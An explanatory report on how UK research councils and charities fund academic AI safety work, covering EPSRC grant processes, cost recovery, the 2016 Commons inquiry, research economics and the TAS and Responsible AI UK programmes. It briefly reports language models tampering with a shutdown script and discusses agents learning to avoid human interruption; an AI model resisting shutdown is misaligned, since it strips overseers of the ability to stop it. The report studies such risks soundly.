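# How UK research councils and charities fund academic AI safety research

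## How research money reaches a UK university

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave reliably and as intended. AI companies do a good deal of it, but UK universities do it too. Academics who want to start need money for postdoctoral staff, PhD students and computing time. The usual public source is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds most academic computer science in the country. Other government bodies run their own schemes or joint ones with EPSRC. Money also comes from what is known in Britain as the third sector (organisations that are neither government nor business), which here means charities, trusts and philanthropic foundations.

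### The two public streams

The UK government pays for university research in two ways, an arrangement known as dual support. It gives universities block grants, which they spend on research as they choose. It also gives research councils money for projects, which researchers compete for by writing proposals.

In England, both streams run through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body with nine parts. Seven are research councils, including EPSRC. The other two are Research England, which pays the block grants, and Innovate UK, which mainly supports companies. UKRI gets its core budget from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also includes the AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Professor Dame Ottoline Leyser valedictory* (2025), UKRI's outgoing chief executive said that UKRI directs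 about 45 per cent of public research and development money and other government departments direct the rest.

Research England distributes most of the block grant according to universities' past performance in the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national grading of their research. This part of the grant is called quality-related funding. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own funding bodies for this stream. Researchers don't apply to Research England for particular projects, so the block grant may be paying for a lecturer to spend a day a week on AI safety between grants without the work appearing in any funding database. Research England is now reviewing this institutional funding. *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked* (Salmon and Coe, 2026) describes changes to several of its smaller funds from 2027–28.

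UKRI has a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026–27. It has set aside £3.65 billion for curiosity-driven research, a category that includes the English block grant and support for institutes and facilities. Projects that applicants propose themselves get £815 million across all subjects, less than a tenth of UKRI's budget. Another £1.9 billion goes to government and societal priorities.

### Responsive mode and directed calls

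Responsive mode is one of two ways a researcher can get project money from EPSRC, and it lets the researcher choose the subject. Under its *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*, EPSRC accepts responsive-mode proposals at any time, provided that most of the research falls within engineering and the physical sciences. EPSRC's *Council transition to the new Funding Service* lists the schemes that work this way, including the standard research grant, an award for new investigators and grants for building networks. Responsive mode has no money reserved for safety research. A proposal on how to detect deception in a language model would probably go to the information and communications technology panel and compete with proposals on databases or wireless networks.

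In a directed call, the funder chooses the subject, the sum and the closing date. One example is EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a 2026 competition to set up a single laboratory for new approaches to AI. Universities had to register their intention to bid by 16 March 2026, for a project due to start on 1 May. Each university could lead only one bid, and each researcher could appear on only one. A directed call can still leave researchers a good deal of freedom, as EPSRC let bidders set their own research agenda within fundamental AI.

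Responsive mode suits a subject the funder has not yet noticed, because the idea only has to persuade reviewers. But it is hard for a young field with few senior people to review its proposals. A directed call protects the subject from competition with older fields, but only once someone in government or at the council has decided it deserves money. It also favours groups large enough to put together a bid in weeks. Leyser told the committee that the government's priorities depend on curiosity-driven work for their "fuel", and described the job as balancing the two.

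### From submission to award

For a standard EPSRC grant in responsive mode, the researcher writes the proposal and the university's research office works out the cost. The university submits the proposal because it, not the researcher, will hold the grant. EPSRC staff check that the proposal is eligible and send it to experts in the area, mostly other academics, who write assessments. The applicant can respond to their criticisms. EPSRC then groups the proposal with others for one of four panels, which cover engineering, information and communications technology, mathematical sciences, and physical sciences. It expects to run the panels quarterly.

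The panel ranks the proposals using the reviews and the applicants' replies. EPSRC then funds them in ranked order until the money for that meeting runs out. According to EPSRC's *How we allocate our research budget*, the amount available to each panel depends on the quality of proposals, the level of demand and the funds in hand. A proposal that narrowly misses funding in one quarter might therefore have succeeded in another. Successful applicants see all the reviewers' comments, but EPSRC promises feedback from the panel itself only in exceptional cases, according to its *What happens after you submit your proposal*.

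Across UKRI, the median time to a decision in 2025–26 was 195 days for applicant-led proposals and 127 days for targeted calls, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. UKRI wants to cut these times to 90 and 60 days by 2030–31. Universities usually start recruiting a postdoctoral researcher only after the decision, so most of a year can pass between an idea and the first day of work on it.

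Most proposals fail. EPSRC's success rate, excluding studentships and fellowships, was 31 per cent in 2019–20, 36 per cent in 2020–21, 30 per cent in 2021–22 and 26 per cent in 2022–23, according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council success rates fall as budgets tighten*. The same magazine's *Shockingly low ESRC success rates raise social sciences alarm* reports, from a freedom of information request, that EPSRC funded 452 of 1,902 responsive mode applications in 2022–23, or 23.8 per cent, excluding new investigator awards. EPSRC funded a higher share of the money requested, 30.2 per cent, because larger bids did better. The average award was about £860,000, while the average request was about £680,000.

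Those EPSRC figures are several years old, and the odds of winning an award have probably worsened since. The award rate for the whole of UKRI was 27 per cent in 2023–24, 21 per cent in 2024–25 and 19 per cent in 2025–26, while the number of awards fell from 7,606 to 3,567. These rates include the many companies that apply to Innovate UK, so they differ from EPSRC's own. But UKRI reports that awards fell across its parts, largely because it chose to pause some competitions and commit less money in advance, to keep room in later budgets. Some of the drop may therefore reverse.

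In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it awards funding, to take effect from October. It will trial having its own staff screen applications and reject some before any expert reads them. This would add a stage at EPSRC, where responsive mode had no shortlisting in 2022–23. UKRI will also make wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a competition assess one another's proposals. It plans to limit applications more often where it expects many, and to put its money for government priorities into fewer, larger and longer awards.

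When a funder limits the number of applications from each university, the university has to choose which proposals to submit. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites an earlier review of peer review, which warned that universities may be less practised than funders at choosing between proposals. This risk looks greater for a small specialism such as AI safety. If a university has one AI safety group and can submit only one bid, its selection committee may well have nobody from outside the group who can judge the group's work.

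### Full economic cost

A research project costs a university more than the wages of the people it hires. The university also has to cover the lead professor's time, the team's building space, and the administration of payroll and contracts. The full economic cost is the sum of all this, plus a margin for future investment (UKRI, 2025). Research councils normally pay 80 per cent of it, and the university has to find the rest.

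The first research grant for the Fundamental AI Research Lab, for example, could have a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million. EPSRC would pay 80 per cent of that, or £6 million, and the university would cover the remaining £1.5 million. EPSRC also pays the full cost of a training grant for at least ten PhD students. If the laboratory passes a review, it can apply for a further five-year grant with a full economic cost of up to £40 million, of which EPSRC would pay up to £32 million.

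| Grant | Full economic cost (up to) | EPSRC pays | University finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research grant, 18 months | £7.5 million | £6 million | £1.5 million |
| Training grant, six years | £1.9 million | £1.9 million | Nothing on paper |
| Second research grant, five years | £40 million | £32 million | £8 million |

A university that won everything on offer would therefore take on costs of £9.5 million. Even the training grant leaves it with some costs, because the terms forbid charging supervisors' time to the grant. Much of the university's share consists of costs it already had, such as professors' salaries and heating. It usually pays these from the block grant and students' fees, especially those of international students.

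In practice, universities recover well below 80 per cent of the full economic cost of their research. Universities UK's *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) reports that the average across all funders fell from 72 per cent in 2016–17 to 67 per cent in 2023–24, while the amount universities added from other income rose from £3.9 billion to £6.2 billion. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again* reports that the rate in England and Northern Ireland rose from 65.8 per cent in 2023–24 to 66.6 per cent in 2024–25, but the shortfall still grew, to almost £5.5 billion.

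Inflation and the habit of pricing staff time too low each explain part of the gap. Salmon (2026), in *Universities grasp the nettle of research cost recovery*, reports a survey that asked what happens when a fully costed proposal exceeds a funder's limit. Of the 36 institutions that replied, 17 said that it varied too much to generalise. Ten said they most often cut the investigator's time, three that they cut the project's scope, three that they did not submit, and two that they absorbed the difference. The sample is small, but cutting the investigator's hours in the proposal does not reduce the work, so the academic probably does it anyway at the university's expense.

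### Why charity money costs a university more

A charity usually pays the direct costs of a project, such as equipment, travel and the salary of a new postdoctoral researcher. It often pays nothing towards buildings and central administration, and sometimes nothing for the professor's own time. Charities generally think that donors gave to support a cause, and that the state and the universities themselves should keep universities running.

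Suppose a project has a full economic cost of £1 million, including £600,000 of direct costs. A research council paying 80 per cent of the full cost would contribute £800,000, leaving the university £200,000 short. A charity paying only the direct costs would leave it £400,000 short.

The government offsets some of this shortfall through the Charity Research Support Fund, a part of Research England's block grant that rises with the income a university wins from charities in open competition. The money goes to the university centrally, so a department considering a charity grant may see only the shortfall in its own budget. Universities UK wants charities and universities to make the case together for such support in all four nations of the UK. It also asks charities to publish which costs they will pay, to let universities charge any cost that clearly belongs to a project, and to stop expecting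 universities to make additional contributions. It looks to the Association of Medical Research Charities for much of this, but that association's members fund health research, so any agreement reached there would not bind the foundations that fund AI safety.

Universities have begun to choose among grants on these grounds. *Research cannot be treated as a cost to manage*, by ARMA, the professional association of research managers, draws on workshops with more than 60 managers and reports that institutions are reviewing which opportunities they can afford to pursue. Many may lack the data to compare grants in detail. In the survey that Salmon describes, 14 of the 36 institutions knew their recovery rate by funder, faculty and discipline, and eight had no figures they could base a decision on. Universities UK accepts that a grant that pays poorly can be worth taking for an early-career researcher,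 as long as the university subsidises it deliberately.

As a result, an AI safety researcher's preferred grant, from a foundation that funds work on their exact problem, may be the one the university's finance office likes least. The office's objection should be weaker for a theorist who needs only a laptop than for a chemist who needs a laboratory, but it becomes stronger when a project needs its own computing cluster and staff to run it.

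### What counts as AI safety funding

Alignment research is the part of technical AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. The research councils use the broader label "trustworthy AI", which covers reliability, explanation, fairness, accountability and public acceptance. An experiment on whether a language model hides its aims from its developers is alignment research. A proof that an automatic braking system always stops a train in time is technical safety work but has little to do with alignment. A study of whether patients will accept a diagnosis from a machine fits only under trustworthy AI.

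Any total for "AI safety funding" in the UK depends on whether it covers trustworthy AI, technical safety or only alignment. EPSRC lists £33.7 million for a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and £30.7 million for a consortium on responsible AI. A total for trustworthy AI would include the full £64.4 million. A total for technical safety would exclude the legal and social research, which would have to be identified project by project, and a total for alignment alone would be smaller still. EPSRC's own divisions do not separate these categories. Its AI team has named contacts for "responsible and trustworthy AI" and for "fundamental AI", but none for safety or alignment.

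Adding up programme funding also misses work that no programme paid for. A responsive-mode grant on verifying neural networks may not contain the word "safety", and the block grant has no project titles. With joint schemes, there is also a risk of counting the same money twice. UKRI distributes money for other bodies, including DSIT, so one grant can appear in both a ministry's announcement and a list of awards that UKRI manages. UKRI's statistics separate this money from its own spending.

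## The 2016 parliamentary inquiry and the problem of research without an early payoff

In 2016 a few researchers tried to persuade MPs that AI safety deserved public support. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the forerunner of the committee Leyser addressed in 2025, was holding an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence. Such committees question witnesses and make recommendations, and by convention the government replies, but they have no research budget.

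According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the MPs chose the subject after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, mostly on jobs, skills, industrial robots and ethics. Technical safety research was a small field with few funders anywhere. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, chose 37 teams worldwide from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, described the scheme as the first of its kind.

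### The case put to MPs

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records a hearing on 24 May at which Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for starting research early. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks. One MP, Graham Stringer, asked how anyone could verify that a machine that learns and plans is still doing what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt replied that the question needed more research. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, later asked whether such work was scarce because it was too early or because too few people were doing it.

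"It is mostly that not enough people are doing it," he said. He granted that for most technologies such research would be too early, since it gets easier once there are working systems to study. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so large that people ought to design ahead for more powerful systems.

His evidence for a shortage was thin, and he gave no count of researchers or grants. He thought there was a little general work on what properties automated systems will need, but did not know how much work there was on adding checks to the machine learning systems of the day. He cited surveys in which the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving somewhere between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He said that making such machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that the government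 should not assume it was easy. He suggested that the government support academic research on the subject or carry out its own studies.

The panel before him had been much less worried. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that nobody in the room would be troubled by machines out of control in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. But Jennings also told the MPs that nobody really knew how to verify systems that adapt as they run, and that this called for basic research. AAAI and UKCRC, two bodies of computer scientists, argued similarly in their *Joint Response to the UK Science and Technology Committee Inquiry*, which the committee quoted on the need to prove and test the safety of AI systems before deployment. So the MPs heard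 two arguments for much the same research, one of which didn't depend on any view about human-level AI.

The written evidence dealt more with institutions. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned against leaving the long-term questions to another decade or generation because they seemed too hard, too much like science fiction or less pressing than other issues. He proposed a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, with an explicit long-term focus so that short-term concerns would not always displace long-term ones. It would monitor the field, advise, and bring technologists, academics and officials together, but Price did not ask for a grant programme.

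The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also sent joint evidence with the Global Priorities Project, a policy group, and the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 grants. The committee drew from it a proposal for a "Warnock-style" commission. Mary Warnock had chaired an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, which led to the regulator that still licenses fertility clinics. The proposal concerned how government should use the country's experts and would not in itself have paid for new ones, so Cotton-Barratt's answers were the more direct plea for research support.

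### What EPSRC was funding

Philip Nelson, the head of EPSRC, gave evidence as chair of Research Councils UK, which then represented all seven councils. He said that EPSRC had £30 million to £40 million invested in robotics and autonomous systems. In writing, Research Councils UK gave the figure as £33.8 million, three times the 2010 level. Nelson also listed about five centres for doctoral training, about £25 million of government capital from 2013, £11 million for five projects on autonomous vehicles with Jaguar Land Rover, and about £500,000 for a network linking the main university groups.

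Most of this went on making robots work and getting companies to use them. On ethics, Nelson said that EPSRC had helped draw up principles for robotics and asked researchers to think about the social effects of their projects. He agreed with Jennings that verifying learning systems, which he called the black box problem, was a fundamental problem, but he named no programme devoted to it. However, the MPs had asked him about robotics, so he might not have mentioned any responsive-mode grants on the problem.

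Nelson wanted more money for about half a dozen research hubs, each covering a field such as surgical robots or autonomous cars. He put the cost at hundreds of millions of pounds over five to ten years. One test for bidders would be how much industrial support they could bring. This is sensible for a robotics hub, but a group working on the control of machines that do not yet exist would probably fail the test because it has no product to offer a partner.

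### The report and the government's response

In its October 2016 report, the committee judged that it was too soon to regulate the whole sector, but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI, advise the government on any limits that needed regulation, and run a public dialogue. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

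The committee wanted a Leadership Council for robotics, which ministers had promised in March 2015 but never set up. The council would help write a national strategy that included financial support. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore influenced the chapter on ethics and governance but had little effect on the chapter about research funding. The MPs cited him on Britain's intellectual leadership and on the need to understand how AI systems reach decisions. They proposed an advisory body whose remit did not include awarding grants.

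The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Accounts of what it promised differ. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that the government announced its intention to create the standing commission. A more guarded comment, co-written by Leyser and published by the Royal Society (2017) the day after the reply, welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation.

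The guarded reading fits later events better, since no standing commission opened at the Turing Institute. By mid-2018 the government was answering a different report, from a House of Lords committee on AI. Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) lists the bodies the government then relied on: a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and an AI Council, which gave advice, and an Office for Artificial Intelligence, which coordinated policy. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister's account of progress began with an independent review of how to grow the British AI industry, led by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, and went on to the government's industrial strategy. Philip Nelson had more success, as EPSRC used money from a new industrial strategy fund in 2017 to back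 four university hubs on robots for nuclear sites, offshore platforms and space.

The long-term argument returned years later. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* states that many experts take the possible loss of control over advanced AI seriously, and cites a public fund for alignment research as part of the response. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker still recommended the Warnock committee as a model, this time for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

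### Why private money falls short

Economists had explained decades earlier why this kind of research might be underfunded. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the American economist Richard Nelson argued that a company compares the cost of research with the profit it expects for itself. Basic research often proves useful in fields far from where it began, and a company with a narrow range of products cannot exploit most of those uses. Patents help little because they protect inventions, not facts about nature. The company therefore counts only part of the research's value and spends less on it than would be best for society. Nelson expected large firms with many lines of business to do more basic research than others because they are more likely to have a use for the results.

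Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that research results are hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A company can protect the value of its findings by keeping them secret or charging for a licence, but then fewer people use knowledge that would cost almost nothing to share.

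Delay and uncertainty also discourage companies from funding research. A company has to pay its researchers now and wait years for income that may never come, so it discounts that income heavily. It can't easily insure against failure because, as Arrow pointed out, such insurance would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. He concluded that a market economy would spend too little on research, especially the most basic research.

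Suppose a team finds a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is hiding its aims. Every developer could use the published method, and much of the benefit would go to people who never bought anything from the team's employer. If the method matters most for systems ten years away, the employer's managers may have moved on before the employer sees any benefit. The method also may not work on those systems.

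### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose £1 million of research yields £10 million of benefit to society in ten years' time. The value of that benefit to a funder today is the share the funder counts, divided by (1 + *r*)¹⁰, where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the funder marks down future benefits. A company might capture 5 per cent of the benefit and discount at 10 per cent, while the government might count all of it and discount at 3.5 per cent, which has long been the Treasury's standard rate for judging public projects.

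| Funder | Share of benefit counted | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 5% | 10% | £0.19 million |
| Company with a government's patience | 5% | 3.5% | £0.35 million |
| Company that captures everything | 100% | 10% | £3.86 million |
| Government | 100% | 3.5% | £7.09 million |

The company would turn the project down because, to the company, it is worth less than a fifth of what it costs. The government would get back about seven times its money. Most of the difference comes from the share of the benefit each captures. Even a company as patient as the government would turn the project down, but an impatient company would accept it if it captured all the benefit. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the company breaks even if it captures about 26 per cent of the benefit.

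Delay matters more over longer periods. If the benefit took 30 years to arrive, even a company that captured all of it would value it at only £0.57 million and refuse to fund the research, while the government would value it at £3.56 million.

Multiplying the project's value by its chance of success accounts for uncertainty. With a one-in-five chance, the project is worth £1.4 million to the government and about £40,000 to the company. The government should refuse to fund it if the chance is below about 14 per cent, so the argument does not justify funding every project that is unlikely to succeed.

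The two discount rates are not directly comparable, because a company's rate includes an allowance for risk and the Treasury's mostly does not. But even at 10 per cent the government would value the project at £3.86 million, so there is still a case for paying for it.

A harder objection is that the British government would be paying for a worldwide benefit. The UK produces roughly 3 per cent of the world's output. If it received 3 per cent of the £10 million and counted nothing else, the project would be worth £0.21 million to it, hardly more than to the company. Nelson and Arrow's economics then implies that governments should pay together, or that each should wait for another to pay. A purely national case for a British grant has to rest on benefits that stay in the country, such as trained people or officials who know whom to ask.

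### How much spending the risk would justify

The worked example assumes the size of the benefit. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones tries to estimate it for the most extreme case, in which AI kills everyone. He starts from the value that American government agencies place on preventing one death, which is about $10 million and is based on evidence such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Spending 5 to 10 per cent of national income a year could be worthwhile if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years and the spending removes the risk completely.

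Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He then assumes that spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns, instead of removing it entirely. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if people care nothing for future generations.

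One per cent of British GDP is about £30 billion, more than three times UKRI's whole budget. But Jones's figure covers anything that lowers the risk, not only research grants. It also depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a given sum removes, and nobody has measured either. If spending does nothing to reduce the risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however great the risk. A field with few senior researchers also could not use £30 billion sensibly.

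Jones's method weakens the objection about national benefit. Suppose a British programme lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in a million. Among the UK's roughly 69 million residents, that would avoid 69 expected deaths. At about £2 million each, close to the figure British officials use for road safety, the benefit would be £138 million. Even without counting benefits to other countries, this would justify a programme costing tens of millions of pounds. However, no funder can tell whether a programme reduces the risk by that much, or at all.

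### What companies already pay for

Companies were already doing some safety research in 2016, when one could still picture them leaving it to universities. The committee's report mentioned joint work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on interrupting AI systems safely, and a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities on practical safety problems. AI companies have since built large safety teams, and some of their work clearly helps sell products.

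Learning from human preferences is the best example of safety research that companies will do without a research council's encouragement, because it makes their models more useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour, asked which was closer to the goal, and trained the system on the answers. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Their raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

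A public funder needs to judge which safety work would not be profitable for companies. A company has good reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or inventing legal cases, because it would otherwise lose business. It has less reason to develop methods that mainly help its rivals, to study failures that would appear only in systems several generations away, or to pay outsiders who might show that its product should not be on sale. Companies also have less reason to fund theory with no obvious application, or work on the safety of freely downloadable models, since the developers of these models may earn little from them and cannot recall them.

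A company's incentive to reduce very large risks is also limited, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A disaster ten times the company's value costs its shareholders the same as one equal to it. Market concentration has the opposite effect on incentives. A handful of firms build the most advanced systems, and one with a large share of the market might capture the 26 per cent that the worked example requires. It might also expect any serious accident to bring regulation down on the whole industry. Companies probably fund a larger share of alignment research than Nelson and Arrow would have predicted for a competitive market. Arrow's other point still applies, because a company that gains an advantage from a safety method has a reason to keep it to itself.

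The argument for public money is strongest where companies have little reason to do the work and academics have the means to do it. Some of the work that companies neglect needs the newest models or very large amounts of computing power, and an academic with a grant may be unable to get either.

### Short-term incentives outside companies

University researchers face pressure for early results even when no company is demanding them. Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine learning researcher, told the committee that people in his field had concentrated on slightly improving performance at well-defined tasks, such as classifying images, and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as secondary. A small gain on a standard test can quickly be turned into a paper, and a student's career may depend on that paper.

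Assessment can have the same effect. Until 2020 the research councils asked applicants to explain how their work would lead to wider benefits. In 2021 the Research Excellence Framework (REF) gave a quarter of its marks to impact outside academia. A REF 2021 case study from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cites the philosopher Adrian Currie, who argues that research on existential risk needs a particular kind of creativity and that the incentives in most traditional sciences are poorly suited to it.

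REF 2021 let universities claim effects between 2013 and 2020 from research going back to 2000, so an idea had up to two decades to produce them. Even so, the rules favoured long-term work that attracted public attention early. Oxford entered the Future of Humanity Institute's work on the dangers of advanced AI as a case study, built partly on Nick Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence*. A panel could credit the book's influence on readers and policymakers long before anyone knew whether its warnings were right. A mathematical result that might make an AI system controllable in 2035 would have had no comparable influence by 2020.

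Ministers are no more patient. They promised a robotics Leadership Council in March 2015, but it came to nothing because, as Buckingham told the MPs, there was "a change of Government and a slight change of direction". This supports Price's wish for a standing body, although the government could have abolished that too. The low discount rate in the worked example therefore describes how a government ought to value research. A funder that changes priorities every few years behaves more like the company, and may be worse, since it can stop a ten-year project in its third year and get nothing for its money.

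### Starting too early, or speeding things up

Cotton-Barratt admitted that research is easier when there are systems to study. The work the committee described as a "kill switch" shows the danger of not waiting for such systems. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied agents that learn by trial and error to gain rewards. If a person keeps interrupting such an agent, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) showed mathematically that some standard learning methods already avoid this problem and that others need only a small change.

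The 2016 proofs solved the problem for a different kind of machine. They do not apply directly to language models, which are trained first on huge amounts of text and became the most widely used AI systems of the following decade. The problem still arises in these models. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found that some of them tampered with a script meant to shut them down.

Extending the worked example shows when waiting is better. Suppose the government could instead spend its £1 million in five years, when researchers would know enough to produce £20 million of benefit, still arriving in year ten. Waiting would be worth more than starting now, unless there were a better than even chance that the dangerous systems arrived before the research was finished. Somebody who expects slow progress in AI, or who thinks safety research can be done quickly once the systems exist,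 should therefore want to hold much of the money back. Higher stakes don't change this, because they raise the value of both options in proportion. They do affect whether early work is worth its cost at all, which was Cotton-Barratt's point, and they can justify spending some money now and more later. Some things, such as training researchers, also take years however much money arrives at the end.

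Safety research can also make AI more capable. Learning from human preferences began partly as a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. A company would probably have funded a result like that without a public grant, and the result may bring powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to solve the remaining safety problems. But developers adopt a safety method more readily when it improves their product, and they may not use one that makes AI safer but worse. A council can ask applicants who would use a positive result first and what they would use it for, since it cannot judge a proposal's safety by its title.

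## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and Responsible AI UK

Before 2026, the research councils approached AI safety through two large programmes. The first, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), covered driverless cars, drones, robots and software that act with little or no human control. EPSRC had it in place by the end of 2020, and it included work on verifying machines that learn. In 2016 Philip Nelson had named no EPSRC programme devoted to that work. The second programme, Responsible AI UK, followed in 2023 and covered almost every use of AI.

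### A hub and six nodes

Academics proposed the subject through an EPSRC scheme called Big Ideas. EPSRC then got the money from UKRI's £831 million Strategic Priorities Fund, outside its own budget. The fund supported work that crossed disciplines and served government priorities. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), a UKRI-commissioned evaluation of all 34 programmes in the fund, describes a hurried selection. Deadlines were so short that bidders tended to submit ideas they had already developed and that were "looking for a home". The panel dropped a plan to score and rank the bids, and its minutes suggest that it discussed each one only briefly. If the TAS bid was typical, the fund probably expanded existing work more than it started new work.

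The programme cost £33.7 million. Slides from the hub give £11.7 million for a central hub and £3 million for each of six research nodes, over four years (Middleton, 2021). The University of Southampton, which led the hub with Nottingham and King's College London, announced it in June 2020 (*Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*). The nodes followed later that year, and UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists the university leading each one. The last column of the table is used in a later estimate.

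| Node | Lead university | Counted as technical |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Yes |
| Resilience | York | Yes |
| Security | Lancaster | Yes |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Yes |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | No |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | No |

The hub was also a small funder. It planned to support 25 to 80 "pump-priming" projects at any eligible UK research organisation, with a total full economic cost of up to £5 million. Horizon's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021) describes one round of eight to ten 12-month grants of £50,000 to £150,000 each. The hub wanted teams from several disciplines, particularly the social sciences, arts and humanities. It planned to announce the awards in February 2022 for projects starting in March. This left almost no time to recruit, so the grants suited groups that already had a researcher whose contract was running out.

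### Verifying machines that act for themselves

The Autonomy and Verification Group, which took part in the Leicester node, set out to use formal verification and runtime verification. In formal verification, researchers write a mathematical model of a system, state a rule the system must obey, and prove that no sequence of events in the model breaks the rule. In runtime verification, a separate program monitors the real system as it runs and raises an alarm if the system breaks the rule.

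The group concentrated on high-level decisions that involve ethics or regulations, such as whether a robot should carry out an instruction that would break a safety rule. The part of a robot that makes these decisions can be a fairly compact set of rules, so it is feasible to prove how it will behave. The part that recognises objects is usually a large neural network, and nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers might prove that a car always brakes when its vision system reports a pedestrian, but they can't prove in the same way that the vision system will report one. Language models are harder still because they have no separate set of rules to prove things about, though a monitor can still track what they do.

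Bristol's TAS Functionality Node studied machines whose functions change after they go into use. A drone might pass its safety tests and then learn something that makes the results out of date. The node's farewell notice lists as a key finding that such changes affect how people need to specify, design, verify and regulate the machines. Jennings had told MPs much the same in 2016, so this finding alone would be a small result for £3 million of funding, but the node also reports developing new approaches.

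Technopolis credits TAS with informing the Transport AI Action Plan, which the Department for Transport published in 2025. Technopolis's other results cover the whole Strategic Priorities Fund. Papers from the fund had a field-adjusted citation score of 1.65, against 1.53 for UKRI papers and 1.34 for UK papers generally. Grant holders reported 1.78 contributions to policy for every £1 million, compared with 0.64 across UKRI. That gap is to be expected because the fund favoured programmes with a government partner. Neither citations nor policy contributions show whether an autonomous system became safer. UKRI had expected 12 of the 34 programmes to have final impact evaluations by April 2025, but only five did. Technopolis also could not measure what would have happened without the fund, so how much TAS added is unknown.

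### How Responsible AI UK passes on its money

In June 2023 UKRI announced £31 million for a consortium on responsible and trustworthy AI, also led by Southampton (*£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*). UKRI later added £4 million, and by January 2026 the consortium had put more than £17 million of its £35 million into projects, according to Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants* (2026).

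Responsible AI UK's *Collaboration Grant* lists six competitions between July 2023 and November 2025, covering impact from existing research, international partnerships, large "keystone" projects, skills, fellowships for academics starting companies, and short collaborations. The keystone competition was the largest. According to UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, it offered grants of £2 million to £3.5 million, at 80 per cent of full economic cost, for up to 47 months. Each university could submit only one full application, and each researcher could appear on only one.

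The competition opened on 30 November 2023, and teams had until 15 December to assemble a consortium from several universities and disciplines and register their interest. Winners had to set aside a fifth of their money and time for joint work that they would define later with the rest of the programme. They could not extend the project, and their spending in any year could not differ from the plan by more than 5 per cent. For a £3.5 million grant spread evenly, that margin is about £45,000 a year, less than a postdoctoral researcher usually costs. A team that took too long to hire one could therefore lose the money.

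Three projects won about £3.5 million each, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. PROBabLE Futures, at Northumbria, studies what happens when police and courts use AI systems whose outputs are only probably right. The other two projects are more technical.

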